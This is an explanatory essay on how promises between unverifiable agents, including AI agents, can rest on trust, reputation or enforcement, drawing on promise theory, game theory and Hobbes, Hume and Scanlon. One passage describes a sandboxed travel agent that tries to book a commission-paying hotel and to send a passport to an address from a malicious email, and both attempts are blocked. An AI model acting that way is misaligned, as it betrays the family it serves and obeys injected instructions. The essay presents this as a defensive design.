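# Promises backed by trust and reputation when agents cannot be fully verified

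## What a promise is and what can stand behind it

A promise is a statement by one agent, the promiser, to another, the promisee, that the promiser will do or refrain from doing a specified thing. Either may be a person, a company, a government or, in recent years, an AI agent, which is a program that uses a language model to buy, book and negotiate for its owner. Promises let agents cooperate when one acts now and the other acts later. This works only if the agent acting first has some reason to expect the other to follow through.

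Often the reason to rely on a promise is that a court can enforce it. But many promises cannot be enforced in court, and the promisee usually cannot inspect the promiser to see what it will do. States are in this position with one another, as are people who trade in illegal markets and, increasingly, software agents that work for different owners. The observer is the agent that still has to decide whether to act as if the promiser will perform. It is usually the promisee, but it can be a third party, such as a bank that lends against a delivery another firm has promised.

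### Promises, predictions, plans, threats and contracts

In *Promises and Contract Law*, Hogg bases a definition of a promise on how people ordinarily talk about promising. The promiser has to show its commitment in a way others can observe, so a private resolution does not count. The promiser does not have to use the word "promise". A plain "yes" is enough if the question was whether the speaker undertakes to get a package delivered tomorrow, and a handshake may be too. A promise may be free, as when somebody offers to mend a neighbour's fence, or the promiser may ask for something in return. A promise may also be conditional.

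A promise is also made to someone in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) contrasts the duty not to harm, which everyone owes to everyone, with the duty to keep a promise, which the promiser owes only to the promisee. The promisee can normally cancel this duty, or "release" the promiser from it. Thomas Hobbes argued from this that nobody can be bound by a promise to himself, because whoever can bind himself can also release himself.

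Several other kinds of statement can use the same words as a promise. Hogg's example is "I will pay you what I owe you next week." A debtor waiting for a salary may mean this as a prediction, as in "You will probably have the money by next week." If the money does not come, the debtor was only wrong about the future. The debtor may instead be stating an intention, as in "I am planning to pay you next week", and the creditor has little standing to object if the plan changes. A debtor who says "I promise to pay you next week" needs the creditor's consent to change the plan. The listener has to judge from the circumstances which of these the speaker means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives a similar example, "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, an order or a threat.

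The same entry covers insincere promises. Someone who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming has still made a promise and is committed to coming. An observer who hears a promise therefore learns what the promiser has committed itself to, but not what it plans to do.

A threat is also a commitment to act later. "Pay me by next week or I will tell your employer about the debt" can bind the creditor as firmly as a promise binds the debtor. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, distinguishes the two by what they pledge: a threat pledges harm if the other side acts against the speaker's wishes, and a promise pledges benefits if the other side goes along. The speaker therefore bears the burden of following through when a threat fails or a promise succeeds. In both cases the other side has already acted, so the speaker may no longer have an incentive to follow through.

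Promises also differ from threats in that the recipient can cancel them. The economist Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a promise as a commitment to the other party in the bargain. That party can safely hold the power to cancel a promise because they normally want it kept, whereas the target of a threat would cancel it at once. Course notes at Hong Kong Polytechnic University summarise a related condition from the philosopher John Searle, that the speaker must believe the promised act is good for the hearer. "I promise I will hit you" fails that condition and comes across as a threat, even though it uses the verb "promise".

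These categories are harder to separate if, as some philosophers hold, promises bind because they create expectations that the promiser then has a duty not to disappoint. Critics such as Joseph Raz reply that warnings and threats create expectations too, so this theory doesn't explain what is special about a promise. The objection is important for deciding whom a breach wrongs and who may waive the duty, but an observer who only wants to know what will happen can set it aside, because a believable warning and a believable promise are both evidence about future conduct.

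The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law that Verkerke reprints in *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts*, defines a contract as a promise, or a set of promises, for whose breach the law gives a remedy. If the debtor signs a loan agreement and a court will order repayment, the promise to pay next week is a contract. The *Restatement* defines a promise, without mentioning remedies, as a show of intention that justifies the promisee in understanding that the promiser has made a commitment. So a promise with no legal force is still a complete promise, but the promisee has one less reason to expect performance.

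### Enforcement, verification, trust and reputation

Enforcement is an outside power that compels performance or penalizes breach, such as a court that awards damages or an online marketplace that confiscates a seller's deposit. Verification means checking, before relying on an agent, that it will do what it says, for instance by reading its code or obtaining a proof. When neither is available, the observer relies on trust, which is one agent's own expectation that another will keep a given promise. Trust can be expressed as a probability when a number is useful. Reputation is an assessment of an agent's reliability that passes from one agent to another. A client that has bought from the same supplier ten times has its own grounds for trust. A newcomer who asks that client about the supplier learns the supplier's reputation and has to decide how much to trust the supplier on that basis.

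In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes argued that whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards, because words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger without the fear of some coercive power. Most countries now have such a power, but it does not secure every promise. Schelling gives several examples. The law may refuse to enforce an agreement on prices, and a plaintiff who wins a case against a contractor with no assets collects nothing. A kidnapper and his prisoner may both want a binding promise of silence in exchange for release, yet find no way to make one.

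*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that the law does not generally recognise an AI agent as a person that must answer for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may remain liable. That liability is of little use if nobody can identify them or they are outside the court's jurisdiction. Even if the agent itself had a legal duty, that alone would not give it a reason to comply.

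Going to court is also expensive, and contracts never cover everything. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) gives the example of confidentiality agreements, which the protected party has to monitor at its own expense and litigate after the secret is out. A court also has to be able to tell that a breach occurred. A voter who sells his vote in a secret election leaves no evidence of how he voted, and a government that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible" can always say that it tried. The parties may then have to tie the bargain to something they can see. Schelling notes that the vote buyer may have to pay if the candidate wins, regardless of how the voter voted. This bargain is cruder because the payment depends mostly on things outside the promiser's control.

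Verification is attractive because it settles in advance whether a promise will be kept. If two programs can read each other's source code before they deal, each can in principle work out what the other will do. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 and called it program equilibrium. Schlegel and Sun note that it becomes difficult when an outsider cannot inspect all of the code, or when the owner can change it after the inspection. Both conditions apply to commercial agents. A client that hires another company's agent may have no way to see how it chooses between options, and the company can replace the underlying model overnight.

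Special hardware solves part of this problem. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that can give outsiders cryptographic evidence of exactly which code is running inside it, a technique called remote attestation. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on these environments that exploit cache timing, speculative execution and patterns of memory access. Attestation also has a more basic limit, which I think is more important. If a program is too complicated to predict, as language models are, outsiders can know exactly which program is running and still not know what it will do with a particular request.

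By contrast, the design in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* enforces promises without relying on the promiser's goodwill. Two parties sign a contract in a formal language, and the agent that does the work runs inside a sandbox, the Airlock, which controls its only channel to the world. Before each action, such as a payment or a booking, the agent must supply a machine-checkable proof that the contract's clauses will hold throughout the action, whatever the outcome. If the proof fails, the action does not run. In the worked example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, which may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no qualifying rating. It also blocks an attempt to send the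 passport to an address from a malicious email, without having to detect the trick. When the agent proves that the bookings and the visa are in place, the Airlock pays the agency 300 euros that it has held from the start. If the visa is refused or 30 days run out, the family gets the money back. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold for every agent, including hostile ones, provided that the Airlock works as specified and the descriptions of the tools are accurate. However, the parties have to write the agreement formally and correctly (a contract could require a flight and a hotel but omit the requirement that their dates match), and the agent has to find its proofs with acceptable effort. Ciliberto and colleagues leave the evaluation of practical use to later work.

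### The supplier's promise

For example, a client agent and a supplier agent may have no such machinery available. The client wants a dataset worth 100 to it, and the supplier can produce it for 25. The supplier asks for 40 in advance and promises to deliver afterwards.

| What happens | Client's gain | Supplier's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The client pays and the supplier delivers | 100 − 40 = 60 | 40 − 25 = 15 |
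| The client pays and the supplier does not deliver | −40 | 40 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

If the supplier keeps the promise, the two parties gain 75 in total. If it breaks the promise, 40 moves from one party to the other and nobody produces anything.

Suppose that the client and the supplier will deal only once, that nobody else will ever hear about it, and that the supplier cares only about its own payoff. We can solve the game by starting from the last move. Once the supplier has the 40, it ends up with 15 if it delivers and 40 if it doesn't, because the work would cost it 25. It therefore breaks its promise. A client that knows this expects to lose 40 by paying, so it doesn't pay. Both end up with nothing, although the client would have gained 60 and the supplier 15 if both had gone through with the deal.

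The promise doesn't change any number in the table. Game theorists call this kind of message cheap talk, because it is free to send and doesn't bind anyone. A supplier that meant to cheat would make the same promise.

If the supplier delivers first instead, the client has an incentive to cheat, because once it has the dataset it gains 60 by paying and 100 by not paying. The supplier foresees a loss of 25 and never starts work. Schelling analyses a game with this structure and finds that whoever goes first, the other has an incentive to cheat. One binding promise from the side that moves second is enough to solve this problem.

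The supplier's freedom to cheat also hurts the supplier, which loses the 15 it could have earned. Schelling notes that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. That right is worth having because it gives a corporation the power to make a promise. If the supplier could expose itself to a guaranteed penalty of more than 25 for non-delivery, keeping the promise would pay better than breaking it, and the client could safely go ahead.

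The penalty has to be likely as well as large. Suppose a court would make the supplier return the 40, but the client wins such an order only with probability *q*. Breaking the promise then earns the supplier 40 − 40*q* on average, which is less than 15 only when *q* is greater than 62.5 percent. Verification also costs money, and an inspection that costs the client 60 uses up the client's entire gain from the deal.

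All of this assumes that the supplier considers only a single payment. A supplier that hopes for more orders, or that minds breaking its word, has more to consider than the difference between 15 and 40.

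## What can and cannot be inferred from a promise

A client learns something from a supplier's promise even if it knows nothing about the supplier's motives. Computer scientists have tried to specify what can be inferred, because a program that receives a promise needs definite rules for what to conclude from it. Promise theory treats a promise as information about how an agent will behave, while the theory of social commitments treats it as something one agent owes another.

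### The notation of promise theory

The computer scientist Mark Burgess proposed promise theory in 2004, in connection with CFEngine, a program that manages computers in data centres. CFEngine's agents followed their own policies, and Burgess wanted to describe their cooperation without assuming that anyone could command them. The theory's basic rule is that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) restates this rule for AI agents.

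An agent here is anything that can act or change independently and whose inner workings outsiders cannot see. It can even be an object, such as a resistor whose coloured bands promise 500 ohms to within 5 percent. *A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) defines a promise as an apparent intention that the promiser has documented for at least one other agent. This is wider than the everyday meaning because it includes statements about the past, such as "I promise you that I fed your cat", and plans that other people find out about. For example, someone who plans a surprise party for a friend and mentions it to a third person has made a promise about the friend, even though the friend doesn't know about it. A promise's scope is the set of agents who know about it.

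The basic notation is an arrow from the promiser *S* to the promisee *R*, labelled with the content or "body" *b*:

*S* —*b*→ *R*

The body of a promise has a type, which is what the promise is about, and a constraint, which narrows it down. If the supplier promises to deliver the dataset by Friday, the type is delivery, and the constraint is that it must be this dataset and arrive by Friday.

A plus sign marks an offer and a minus sign marks an acceptance:

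*S* —(+*b*)→ *R* (*S* will provide *b*)

*R* —(−*b*)→ *S* (*R* will accept *b*)

A promise to deliver something does not imply a promise to accept it, or the reverse. A supplier's offer to send a file, for example, does not show that the client will open its server to receive it. When both promises exist, the agents can exchange only what both promises cover. If the supplier offers delivery from Monday to Friday and the client accepts files from Wednesday to Sunday, the file can arrive from Wednesday to Friday. If the days don't overlap, the client won't receive the file even if both sides keep their promises.

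The rule that an agent can promise only its own behaviour matters most when third parties are involved. Suppose the supplier keeps the dataset with a hosting company. The supplier can promise to ask the host for the file, to pay the host's bill or to keep a second copy elsewhere. If it says "our host will send you the file", the client has only a forecast of what the host will do, not a promise from the host. Promises also do not combine along the chain. If the host promises the file to the supplier and the supplier promises it to the client, the host has still promised the client nothing.

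Some agents control others, as a company controls a program it can stop or rewrite. Such a program isn't autonomous in the sense the theory requires. The theory lets the analyst draw an agent's boundary wherever it is useful, so it is simplest to treat the company and its program as one agent making one promise.

### Conditions and conflicts

A promise of *b* on condition *C* has the body *b*|*C*. In *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2006), Bergstra and Burgess give a rule for removing the condition:

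*S* —(*b*|*C*)→ *R* together with *S* —(*C* holds)→ *R* gives *S* —*b*→ *R*

A supplier that promises to deliver if its server is running, and also promises that the server will be running, has promised to deliver. If it makes only the first promise, the client cannot count on delivery. Bergstra and Burgess hold that a conditional promise is not truly a promise until the promiser also promises the condition. This does not fit ordinary usage well. An insurer that promises to pay if a house burns down has made a promise, even though it has not promised that the house will burn down. The rule works better as advice about planning. The homeowner cannot count on the insurance money in next year's budget, but can plan on having either the house or the money.

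A promise is often conditional on what somebody else does. Suppose a supplier can deliver only if a data broker sends it the raw records. The supplier cannot promise what the broker will do, so Bergstra and Burgess (2019), in *Promise Theory*, ask it to promise that it will obtain the records and use them. They treat the result as similar to an unconditional promise but not identical, since the client may trust it less. The client may not even know who the broker is.

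Two conditional promises can also block each other. Suppose the supplier promises to deliver if the client has paid, and the client promises to pay if the supplier has delivered. Both may be sincere and neither breaks its promise, but nothing happens. Bergstra and Burgess compare this to a car engine at rest, which needs a starter motor to begin its cycle. One party has to drop its condition and act first, at the risk that the other will not follow. In shops the customer usually goes first by paying, while service providers often have to do the work before they are paid.

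Promises are incompatible, written *b*₁ # *b*₂, when the promiser cannot carry out both. An agent can promise to attend a meeting in Oslo and another in Amsterdam at the same hour, but it can attend only one. An observer who knows of both promises should therefore assign them probabilities of being kept that add to no more than 1. If a supplier promises two clients exclusive use of the same dataset, each client may think the promise it received is 80 percent likely to be kept, but nobody who knew of both promises could consistently assign 80 percent to each. The clients cannot detect the conflict if each is outside the scope of the promise made to the other.

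Bergstra and Burgess consider a server that promises to respond in 4 milliseconds and also promises to respond in 5. An observer gives the first promise a 0.1 probability of being kept and the second 0.2. The probability that the server keeps both is zero. For its reliability in keeping one or the other, they suggest a weighted average, which comes to 0.17. That average may be usable as a rating of the server, but the probability that it keeps one of the two promises is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

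Bergstra and Burgess count a promise as broken once the promiser does something incompatible with it, which includes making an incompatible promise. A client that discovers such a promise can therefore react before the delivery date.

### Orders and obligations

If the client writes "Send me the dataset by Friday", it is trying to get the supplier to act without first getting its agreement. Promise theorists call this an imposition, a term that covers everything from a hint to a command. Burgess compares it to throwing a ball to somebody without arranging it first. *Promise Theory* defines an obligation as an imposition that carries a cost or penalty for non-compliance. An observer who hears of an imposition or an obligation learns what someone wants from the supplier, whereas a promise is the supplier's own statement of what it will do.

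Earlier researchers on multi-agent systems often relied on deontic logic, the logic of "must" and "may". Burgess objects that this encouraged designers to model agents as if someone were commanding them remotely, and that the models did not scale beyond simple controllers. Obligations can also reach an agent from many sources, and when they conflict, the agent lacks the information to resolve the conflict without negotiating with all of them. An agent makes all of its own promises, however, so it can check a new one against the old ones before making it.

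Obligations are also poor evidence about conduct. Bergstra and Burgess point out that a lawgiver cannot know whether an agent has committed to complying, and would do better to obtain a promise from it. They add that computers cannot feel ethical responsibility, so an obligation does little to explain why a program acts.

Promises can be inconsistent, as when someone promises to be in Oslo and in Amsterdam at the same time, so the claim that only obligations can be inconsistent is too strong. A weaker claim is easier to defend, namely that a single promiser is in a position to notice the conflict, but even this fails if a supplier has ten sales agents who don't talk to one another.

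Bergstra and Burgess concede that promises cannot replace every obligation. A witness who promises to tell the truth in court takes on an obligation that, in their view, does not reduce to further promises. They are more hopeful that debts can be rewritten as promises. *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014) considers a customer who has used two hours of a service and owes payment, and replaces this obligation with a set of promises by the provider. The provider promises to send no more bills if the customer pays. It also promises that if the customer does not pay, it will bill again with a penalty and, after a fixed period, sell the claim to a collector.

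This tells the customer what to expect, but not why the provider is entitled to the money. An extortionist could make promises of the same form. Bergstra and Burgess's list of impositions includes a demand for 50 bitcoin, backed by a threat to attack the victim's websites, directly before a demand for 10,000 euros to settle a debt. Someone predicting whether the money will arrive may be able to ignore the difference, but to judge whether a non-payer has broken its word, an observer needs the theory to include some account of who owes what to whom.

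### Who owes what, and who can cancel it

Social commitments supply this. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, use a version that draws on work by Singh in 1999 and by Fornara and Colombetti in 2004. They write a commitment as

*c* = ⟨*A*, *y*, *φ*, *α*⟩

where the debtor *A* owes the creditor *y* the action *α* once the condition *φ* holds. In the running example, the supplier owes the client delivery of the dataset once the client has paid 40. The formula has no separate place for a deadline, so the parties have to write it into the action, for instance as "deliver within five days of payment". Without a deadline the supplier could always say that the dataset was on its way.

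The debtor creates the commitment by agreeing to a request. In Wei and colleagues' setting, for example, an office assistant tells Alice, "Will do. Once the agenda is final, I'll book Maple for Friday." The debtor does not have to act until the condition holds. In the supplier's case, the client's payment makes delivery due. The supplier discharges the commitment by delivering within the five days and violates it if they pass without delivery. The client can also release the supplier, which ends the commitment without a delivery or a breach.

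Not everyone can grant a release. Wei and colleagues call this power "standing" and give it to the creditor, anyone the creditor has named to decide, and anyone the system operator's policy authorises. Rank alone doesn't confer standing. Alice's manager cannot cancel the booking unless the policy allows it, but a junior colleague can if Alice has left the decision to him. He may have no standing to release the assistant from its next promise.

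The assistant also has to distinguish between a release and evidence of a release. If someone without standing to cancel the promise says "Alice told me she doesn't need the room," the promise still holds, but the assistant has good reason to ask Alice. Anyone can report a fact such as "Maple is closed on Friday," and the assistant should check it. If Alice cancels and a colleague without standing then says to go ahead after all, the promise stays cancelled. Language models often get these cases wrong.

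In promise theory, the promiser can end a promise early by withdrawing it. Suppose the client has paid and the supplier writes on Wednesday that it won't deliver. In promise theory, the supplier has withdrawn its promise, but on the social-commitment account it still owes the dataset because it has no authority to release itself. This difference matters to an observer revising its opinion of the supplier, but not to one who only wants to know whether the dataset will arrive.

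A missing delivery does not prove that the supplier broke its promise, because the client may have released the supplier or may never have paid. A marketplace that counts every missing delivery as a broken promise will punish suppliers for cancellations that their clients asked for.

### What does not follow from "A promised to do b"

A's promise to do b does not entail that A intends to do b, can do it or will do it. Each conclusion needs extra premises, and the client has to find its own grounds for those premises.

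The gap between promising and intending is the reason Bergstra and Burgess define a promise by an *apparent* intention. They distinguish five cases, which look like this for the supplier:

| Kind of promise | What lies behind the supplier's words |
|---|---|
| Real | It has settled on delivering and will stick to this unless something overrides it |
| Incidental | It means to deliver at the moment of speaking, but has not committed itself |
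| Indifferent | It has delivery in mind as a possibility, with no preference for it and no conflicting plan |
| Deceptive | It plans to keep the 40 and do nothing |
| Invalid | Its words clash with facts that everyone can see |

The client may hear the same sentence in all but the last case. It can conclude that the supplier intends to deliver only if it assumes that the promise is sincere. To conclude that the supplier will still intend this on Friday, it must also assume that the intention will last. Bergstra and Burgess give the example of someone who passes a shop and intends to buy a gadget, but changes their mind after seeing the price.

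A sincere supplier may still be unable to deliver. Burgess mentions promising 10 parking spaces to 20 cars and 100 seats to 150 passengers, and notes that an agent may overpromise by accident. Such promises can work out if people take turns. The client needs to know that the supplier will have the skill, data and computing time when the work is due. It also needs to know that the supplier has not promised the same computing time to someone else, and that the broker will send its records.

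Even a supplier that intends to deliver and can do so may forget, or its server may fail on the last day. Delivery follows only if the supplier still intends to deliver when the time comes, is able to, and acts on that intention successfully. Small doubts about each step combine into a larger doubt about delivery. If the client assigns a probability of 0.9 to the intention lasting, 0.9 to the supplier then being able to deliver, and 0.95 to the attempt then succeeding, the probability of delivery by this route is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.77.

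A single delivery is also weak evidence that the supplier was sincere. A supplier that planned to cheat may deliver because an automated system sends the file before anyone stops it. That delivery can still count as keeping the promise, because Bergstra and Burgess do not strictly require the promiser to have caused the result. Observers may also disagree about whether a delivery was what the supplier promised, just as two diners who order the same dish can disagree about whether it matches the menu. An exact constraint, such as a list of the fields that every record must contain, leaves less room for disagreement.

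Repeating a promise adds nothing to its content. A supplier that promises the same dataset twice has promised one dataset, although the client may find the promise more believable the second time.

Besides the commitment itself, the client learns that the supplier has risked some of its credibility with everyone in scope. How much it has risked depends on who is listening. Bergstra and Burgess describe an agent A that has publicly promised not to take some action, and then privately promises to support B if B takes it. B may be less certain than before, because A could later deny the private promise or support B only in private. They suggest that B reply in public that it will act if A promises its support before the same audience. B can go ahead with more confidence if A does so, and learns that A may not be trustworthy if A refuses.

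### Trust by type of promise

Since the client can seldom be sure of these extra premises, it has to work with probabilities. Bergstra and Burgess, who also treat trust as an expectation, write it as

*E*ᵣ(*S* —*b*→ *R*), a number between 0 and 1

The subscript stands for the agent that forms the expectation. Two clients with different experience can trust the same supplier to different degrees without either being wrong. The *b* is included because trust is specific to a type of promise. A client might put 0.95 on the supplier delivering on time and 0.6 on it keeping the client's queries confidential. Using the average, 0.775, would make the client too cautious about ordering data and too careless with confidential queries.

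This precision leaves less evidence for each type of promise. When the client has no record of the supplier keeping secrets, *Promise Theory* allows it to borrow from the supplier's record on other kinds of promise, or to start from 0, ½ or 1 according to temperament. The theory does not determine which to use, and Bergstra and Burgess accept that the choice is a matter of each agent's policy. The observer also decides how finely to divide the types, so delivering a thousand records and delivering a billion might be one type or two. An observer has to judge the individual promise as well, since a supplier with a perfect record may still promise something it cannot do, such as finishing a year's work by the next morning.

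Trust does not automatically pass from one agent to the next. Suppose the client trusts an auditor, and the auditor trusts the supplier. The client may trust the auditor with its accounts without knowing whether the auditor judges suppliers well. Bergstra and Burgess propose a more careful inference. If the client trusts the auditor to report on the auditor's own dealings, and the auditor trusts the supplier to deliver to the auditor, the client can conclude that the supplier is reliable towards the auditor. The supplier may still treat a small new client worse than an auditor whose opinion others will hear.

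One weakness of defining trust as an expectation is that the definition covers every reason for expecting performance. A client that watches the supplier's every step may put the probability of delivery at 0.99, yet most people would not call that trust. The probability can fall sharply when the client stops watching, even though the supplier's character has not changed.

### Who answers for a failed promise

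Under Burgess's Downstream Principle, the agents receiving a promise have the final power to decide the outcome. If a provider fails, the receiver "only has its own policy to blame", because it could have found a second provider and planned for the failure. On this view, a chatbot user is responsible for relying on a bad answer.

This is sensible advice to the client, which cannot make the supplier honest but can decide how much to pay in advance and whether to keep an alternative ready. It is less convincing as an account of who caused the loss. In Burgess's own formula, cooperation is the overlap between what one side offers and what the other accepts, so nothing passes between them if either is empty. Either side can therefore prevent a delivery, the supplier by not offering it or the client by refusing it, but neither can bring one about alone. An example in *Promise Theory* has the same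 problem. A doctor promises that some pills will cure a patient, and Bergstra and Burgess place the ultimate responsibility for the cure with the patient, who may not take them. But if the patient takes every pill and stays ill, the failure lies with the pills or the doctor.

A second supplier is not always worth having. Suppose a client believes that each of two independent suppliers has a 0.8 chance of delivering the same dataset, which is worth 100, and each charges 40 in advance. With one supplier, the client's expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 40 = 40. With both, the chance that at least one delivers rises to 0.96, but the expected gain falls to 0.96 × 100 − 80 = 16. A sensible client therefore uses one supplier and loses its 40 one time in five, and such a loss does not mean its policy was wrong.

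The more serious objection is that the principle excuses the promise-breaker. If responsibility always lies with the receiver, a supplier that takes the 40 and does no work seems to have done nothing worth recording. Burgess answers by separating causal responsibility, which concerns the receiver's freedom to go elsewhere, from moral responsibility, which is a human judgement about good or bad intent. He excludes moral responsibility from the analysis of a system, so people can still blame the supplier. His answer also shows how much the principle depends on the receiver having a choice. Burgess says that a receiver with only one provider has effectively promised away its independence, but a patient who needs the only hospital within reach has made no such promise.

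Even with morality set aside, promise theory depends on holding the promiser responsible. Agents lower their trust in those that fail to keep promises, and they can do this only if they attribute the failure to the promiser. *Promise Theory* assigns each promise to the agent that makes it. The principle is most defensible if it is limited to the decision to rely. The client is responsible for having staked 40 on the supplier's word, and may stake less next time, but the supplier is still responsible for not delivering, and other clients have reason to count that against it however careless the first client was.

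## How an unenforced promise can give a reason to rely on it

A client that is accountable for its decision to pay needs some reason to think the supplier will deliver. The obvious reason is that the supplier promised, and people ought to keep their promises. But a common explanation of why the supplier ought to deliver is that the client is counting on it, which makes the reasoning circular. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes, illustrates the circle with a promise to mow a lawn. A must mow B's lawn because B expects it, and B expects it because A must.

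Suppose the supplier would feel obliged to deliver if and only if the client expected delivery. Two situations are then stable. In one, the client expects delivery and pays, and the supplier feels obliged and delivers. In the other, the client expects nothing and the supplier feels no obligation. Nobody is mistaken in either situation, so this circular dependence is not a contradiction. But the client cannot tell from the promise alone which situation it is in.

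A way out has to give the supplier a reason to deliver that does not depend on this client's expectation. For an observer, that reason must also motivate the supplier, who could have a duty to deliver the dataset and ignore it. Philosophers who explain why promises bind are not always trying to explain why people keep them.

### Hobbes and the party that performs first

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that words alone are too weak to assure whoever performs first that the other side will follow. He concludes that if neither side has performed and no common power can compel them to, any reasonable suspicion makes their covenant void. The suspicion has to rest on something new, because a fear that did not stop someone from promising cannot excuse him from performing.

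Hobbes's view changes once one side has performed. He imagines a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever breaking it pays. Hobbes replies that nobody can survive a state of war without allies, and that allies will accept a man who thinks this way only if they misjudge him. They may make that mistake, but he cannot count on it. By this argument, a supplier that has already taken the 40 has a reason to deliver.

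Hobbes does not think this argument makes it safe for a client to pay first, because he doubts that people will act on the reason they have to keep their word. He thinks only fear of the consequences, or pride in not needing to break their word, might hold them to it. He considers such pride too rare to rely on, especially among people who pursue wealth, command or pleasure. His doubt is therefore mainly about motives, so someone who knows that a particular supplier is prudent or proud has less cause to share it.

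### Hume's convention

David Hume, writing in 1739–40, also thought people were mostly selfish, but he believed they could still make promises work. In his example, one farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Each needs the other's help, but neither cares about the other. Whoever helped first would have to rely on the other's gratitude to be helped in return, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

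In *Of the obligation of promises*, Hume first argues that a promiser cannot create an obligation simply by willing it. A promise is not just a resolution, since a resolution alone does not bind anyone, or a desire, since people promise things they would rather not do. The remaining possibility is that the promiser wills the obligation itself, but Hume thinks obligations depend on feelings of approval and disapproval, which nobody can change by deciding to. He compares the supposed power to will an obligation to transubstantiation, in which a form of words changes the nature of an object.

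He adds that the rules of promising look like human inventions. Fear prompts both a wounded man's promise to pay a surgeon and a victim's promise to pay a robber, but only the first promise is binding. Hobbes had held that the victim must also pay, unless the civil law discharges him.

For Hume, a person who says "I promise" expresses a resolution and also "subjects himself to the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails. Pomona College's *Hume on Promises* (2023) describes the convention of promising as two habits: people trust a speaker who uses the special words, and they stop trusting one who doesn't follow through. In *How Conventional Is a Promise?*, Ise (1998) argues that a stated intention alone creates no obligation, but the convention gives the promiser a reason to perform and the promisee a reason to expect it. This breaks the circle because the supplier's reason to deliver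 depends on how other people will treat it later, so it has that reason even if this client never believed the promise.

Mark van Roojen objects in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe* that a practice cannot explain the first promises. He points out that nobody can free-ride on a practice that does not yet exist, so the earliest promisers must have kept their word out of a mistaken belief that they had to. This is a serious problem for John Rawls, who held that anyone who benefits from a just practice has a duty to do his share in it. Van Roojen directs the objection at Hume too, but I think it is less serious for him. Hume's farmers start from self-interest, and a few seasons would teach them that a neighbour who fails to help will work alone next year.

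### Breaches that nobody will discover

Hume's penalty depends on people finding out. Suppose a dying man privately asks a friend to deliver a box of letters to his estranged daughter, and the friend promises to do it. After the man's death, the friend would rather burn the letters. The dead man cannot complain and nobody else knows about the promise, so the friend would lose no one's trust by burning them. Most people would still say he ought to deliver them.

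Liberman (2020) calls promises that lack some usual feature "marginal cases" and observes that most theories of promising struggle with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents deathbed promises as a problem for theories based on expectations, because a dead promisee no longer has expectations to disappoint. Deathbed promises are at least as much of a problem for a theory based on reputation.

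Hobbes replied to the Foole that someone who breaks a promise can't be sure of escaping notice. A nurse may have overheard a deathbed promise, or the dying man may have written to his daughter about it. This is sensible advice when the gain from breaking the promise is small and the possible loss is large. But if a supplier gains 25 by not delivering and puts the chance of discovery at 1 in 100, caution alone will stop it only if it believes discovery would mean losing more than 2,500.

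Hume has a better reply. He says interest is only the "first obligation" to keep promises, and a moral sentiment later joins it, encouraged by public interest, education and politicians. As Pomona College explains, most people in a large society will never hear that someone broke his word, so self-interest is not a reliable motive and a sense of duty has to take over. The friend delivers the letters because he has learned to feel that burning them would be wrong, and he feels this whether or not anyone is watching.

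This reply saves Hume's account of why people keep secret promises, but it changes what the promisee relies on. The dying man depends on his friend's conscience, not on what anyone will think of the friend. Someone in his position needs evidence that the promiser has such a conscience, or at least some idea of how common it is. Experiments with anonymous strangers can help measure how common it is.

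### Duties that come from expectations

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that promises can bind without any convention. In a passage that van Roojen quotes, Scanlon suggests that "I promise to be there at ten o'clock to help you" has the same effect as "I will be there at ten o'clock to help you. Trust me." In his view, the duty to keep a promise comes from a more general rule, Principle F. Roughly, if A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, A knows that B wants assurance about it, and both of them understand all this, then A must do it unless B agrees otherwise or A has a special justification.

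Scanlon's Principle F requires A to do what A promised. He has other principles for cases in which a warning or compensation would be enough. Principle F can apply even if B has lost nothing by relying on A. In Scanlon's "Guilty Secret" example, a man asks someone who knows an embarrassing story about him to promise not to tell it. The man would have behaved the same way without the promise, but he wanted the assurance, and telling the story would still wrong him.

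Scanlon's account also explains why a breach wrongs the client in particular. The supplier should apologise to the client, and the client is the one who can forgive the supplier. If the offence lay in exploiting a shared practice, everyone who upholds the practice would have an equal complaint.

The cost is that the circle comes back. Kolodny and Wallace (2003), in *Promises and Practices Revisited*, argue as follows:

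1. For B to feel assured because Principle F obliges A to act, A must already have that obligation.
2. Principle F gives A the obligation only if B expects A to act.
3. So B must already expect A to act, on some other ground.

The other reason to rely on a promise is the practice of promising. When someone says "I promise", others expect them to follow through because people generally keep their promises. Given that expectation, the promiser can also owe the promisee a duty to perform under Principle F.

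Van Roojen replies that Principle F does not require the expectation to come before the duty, since both can begin at the same moment. The remaining worry is that B's belief that A will act has good grounds only if B already holds it, which looks like wishful thinking. Van Roojen argues that it is too strict to require grounds that don't depend on already holding the belief, because other respectable reasoning would also fail that standard.

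Even if he is right, this may show only that B would not be wrong to expect performance. B would also not be wrong to expect nothing, as in the two stable situations of the client and the supplier. The practice gives B a reason to choose one expectation over the other, because it is evidence about what promisers usually do. An observer has good reason to want that evidence even if the moral duty could exist without it.

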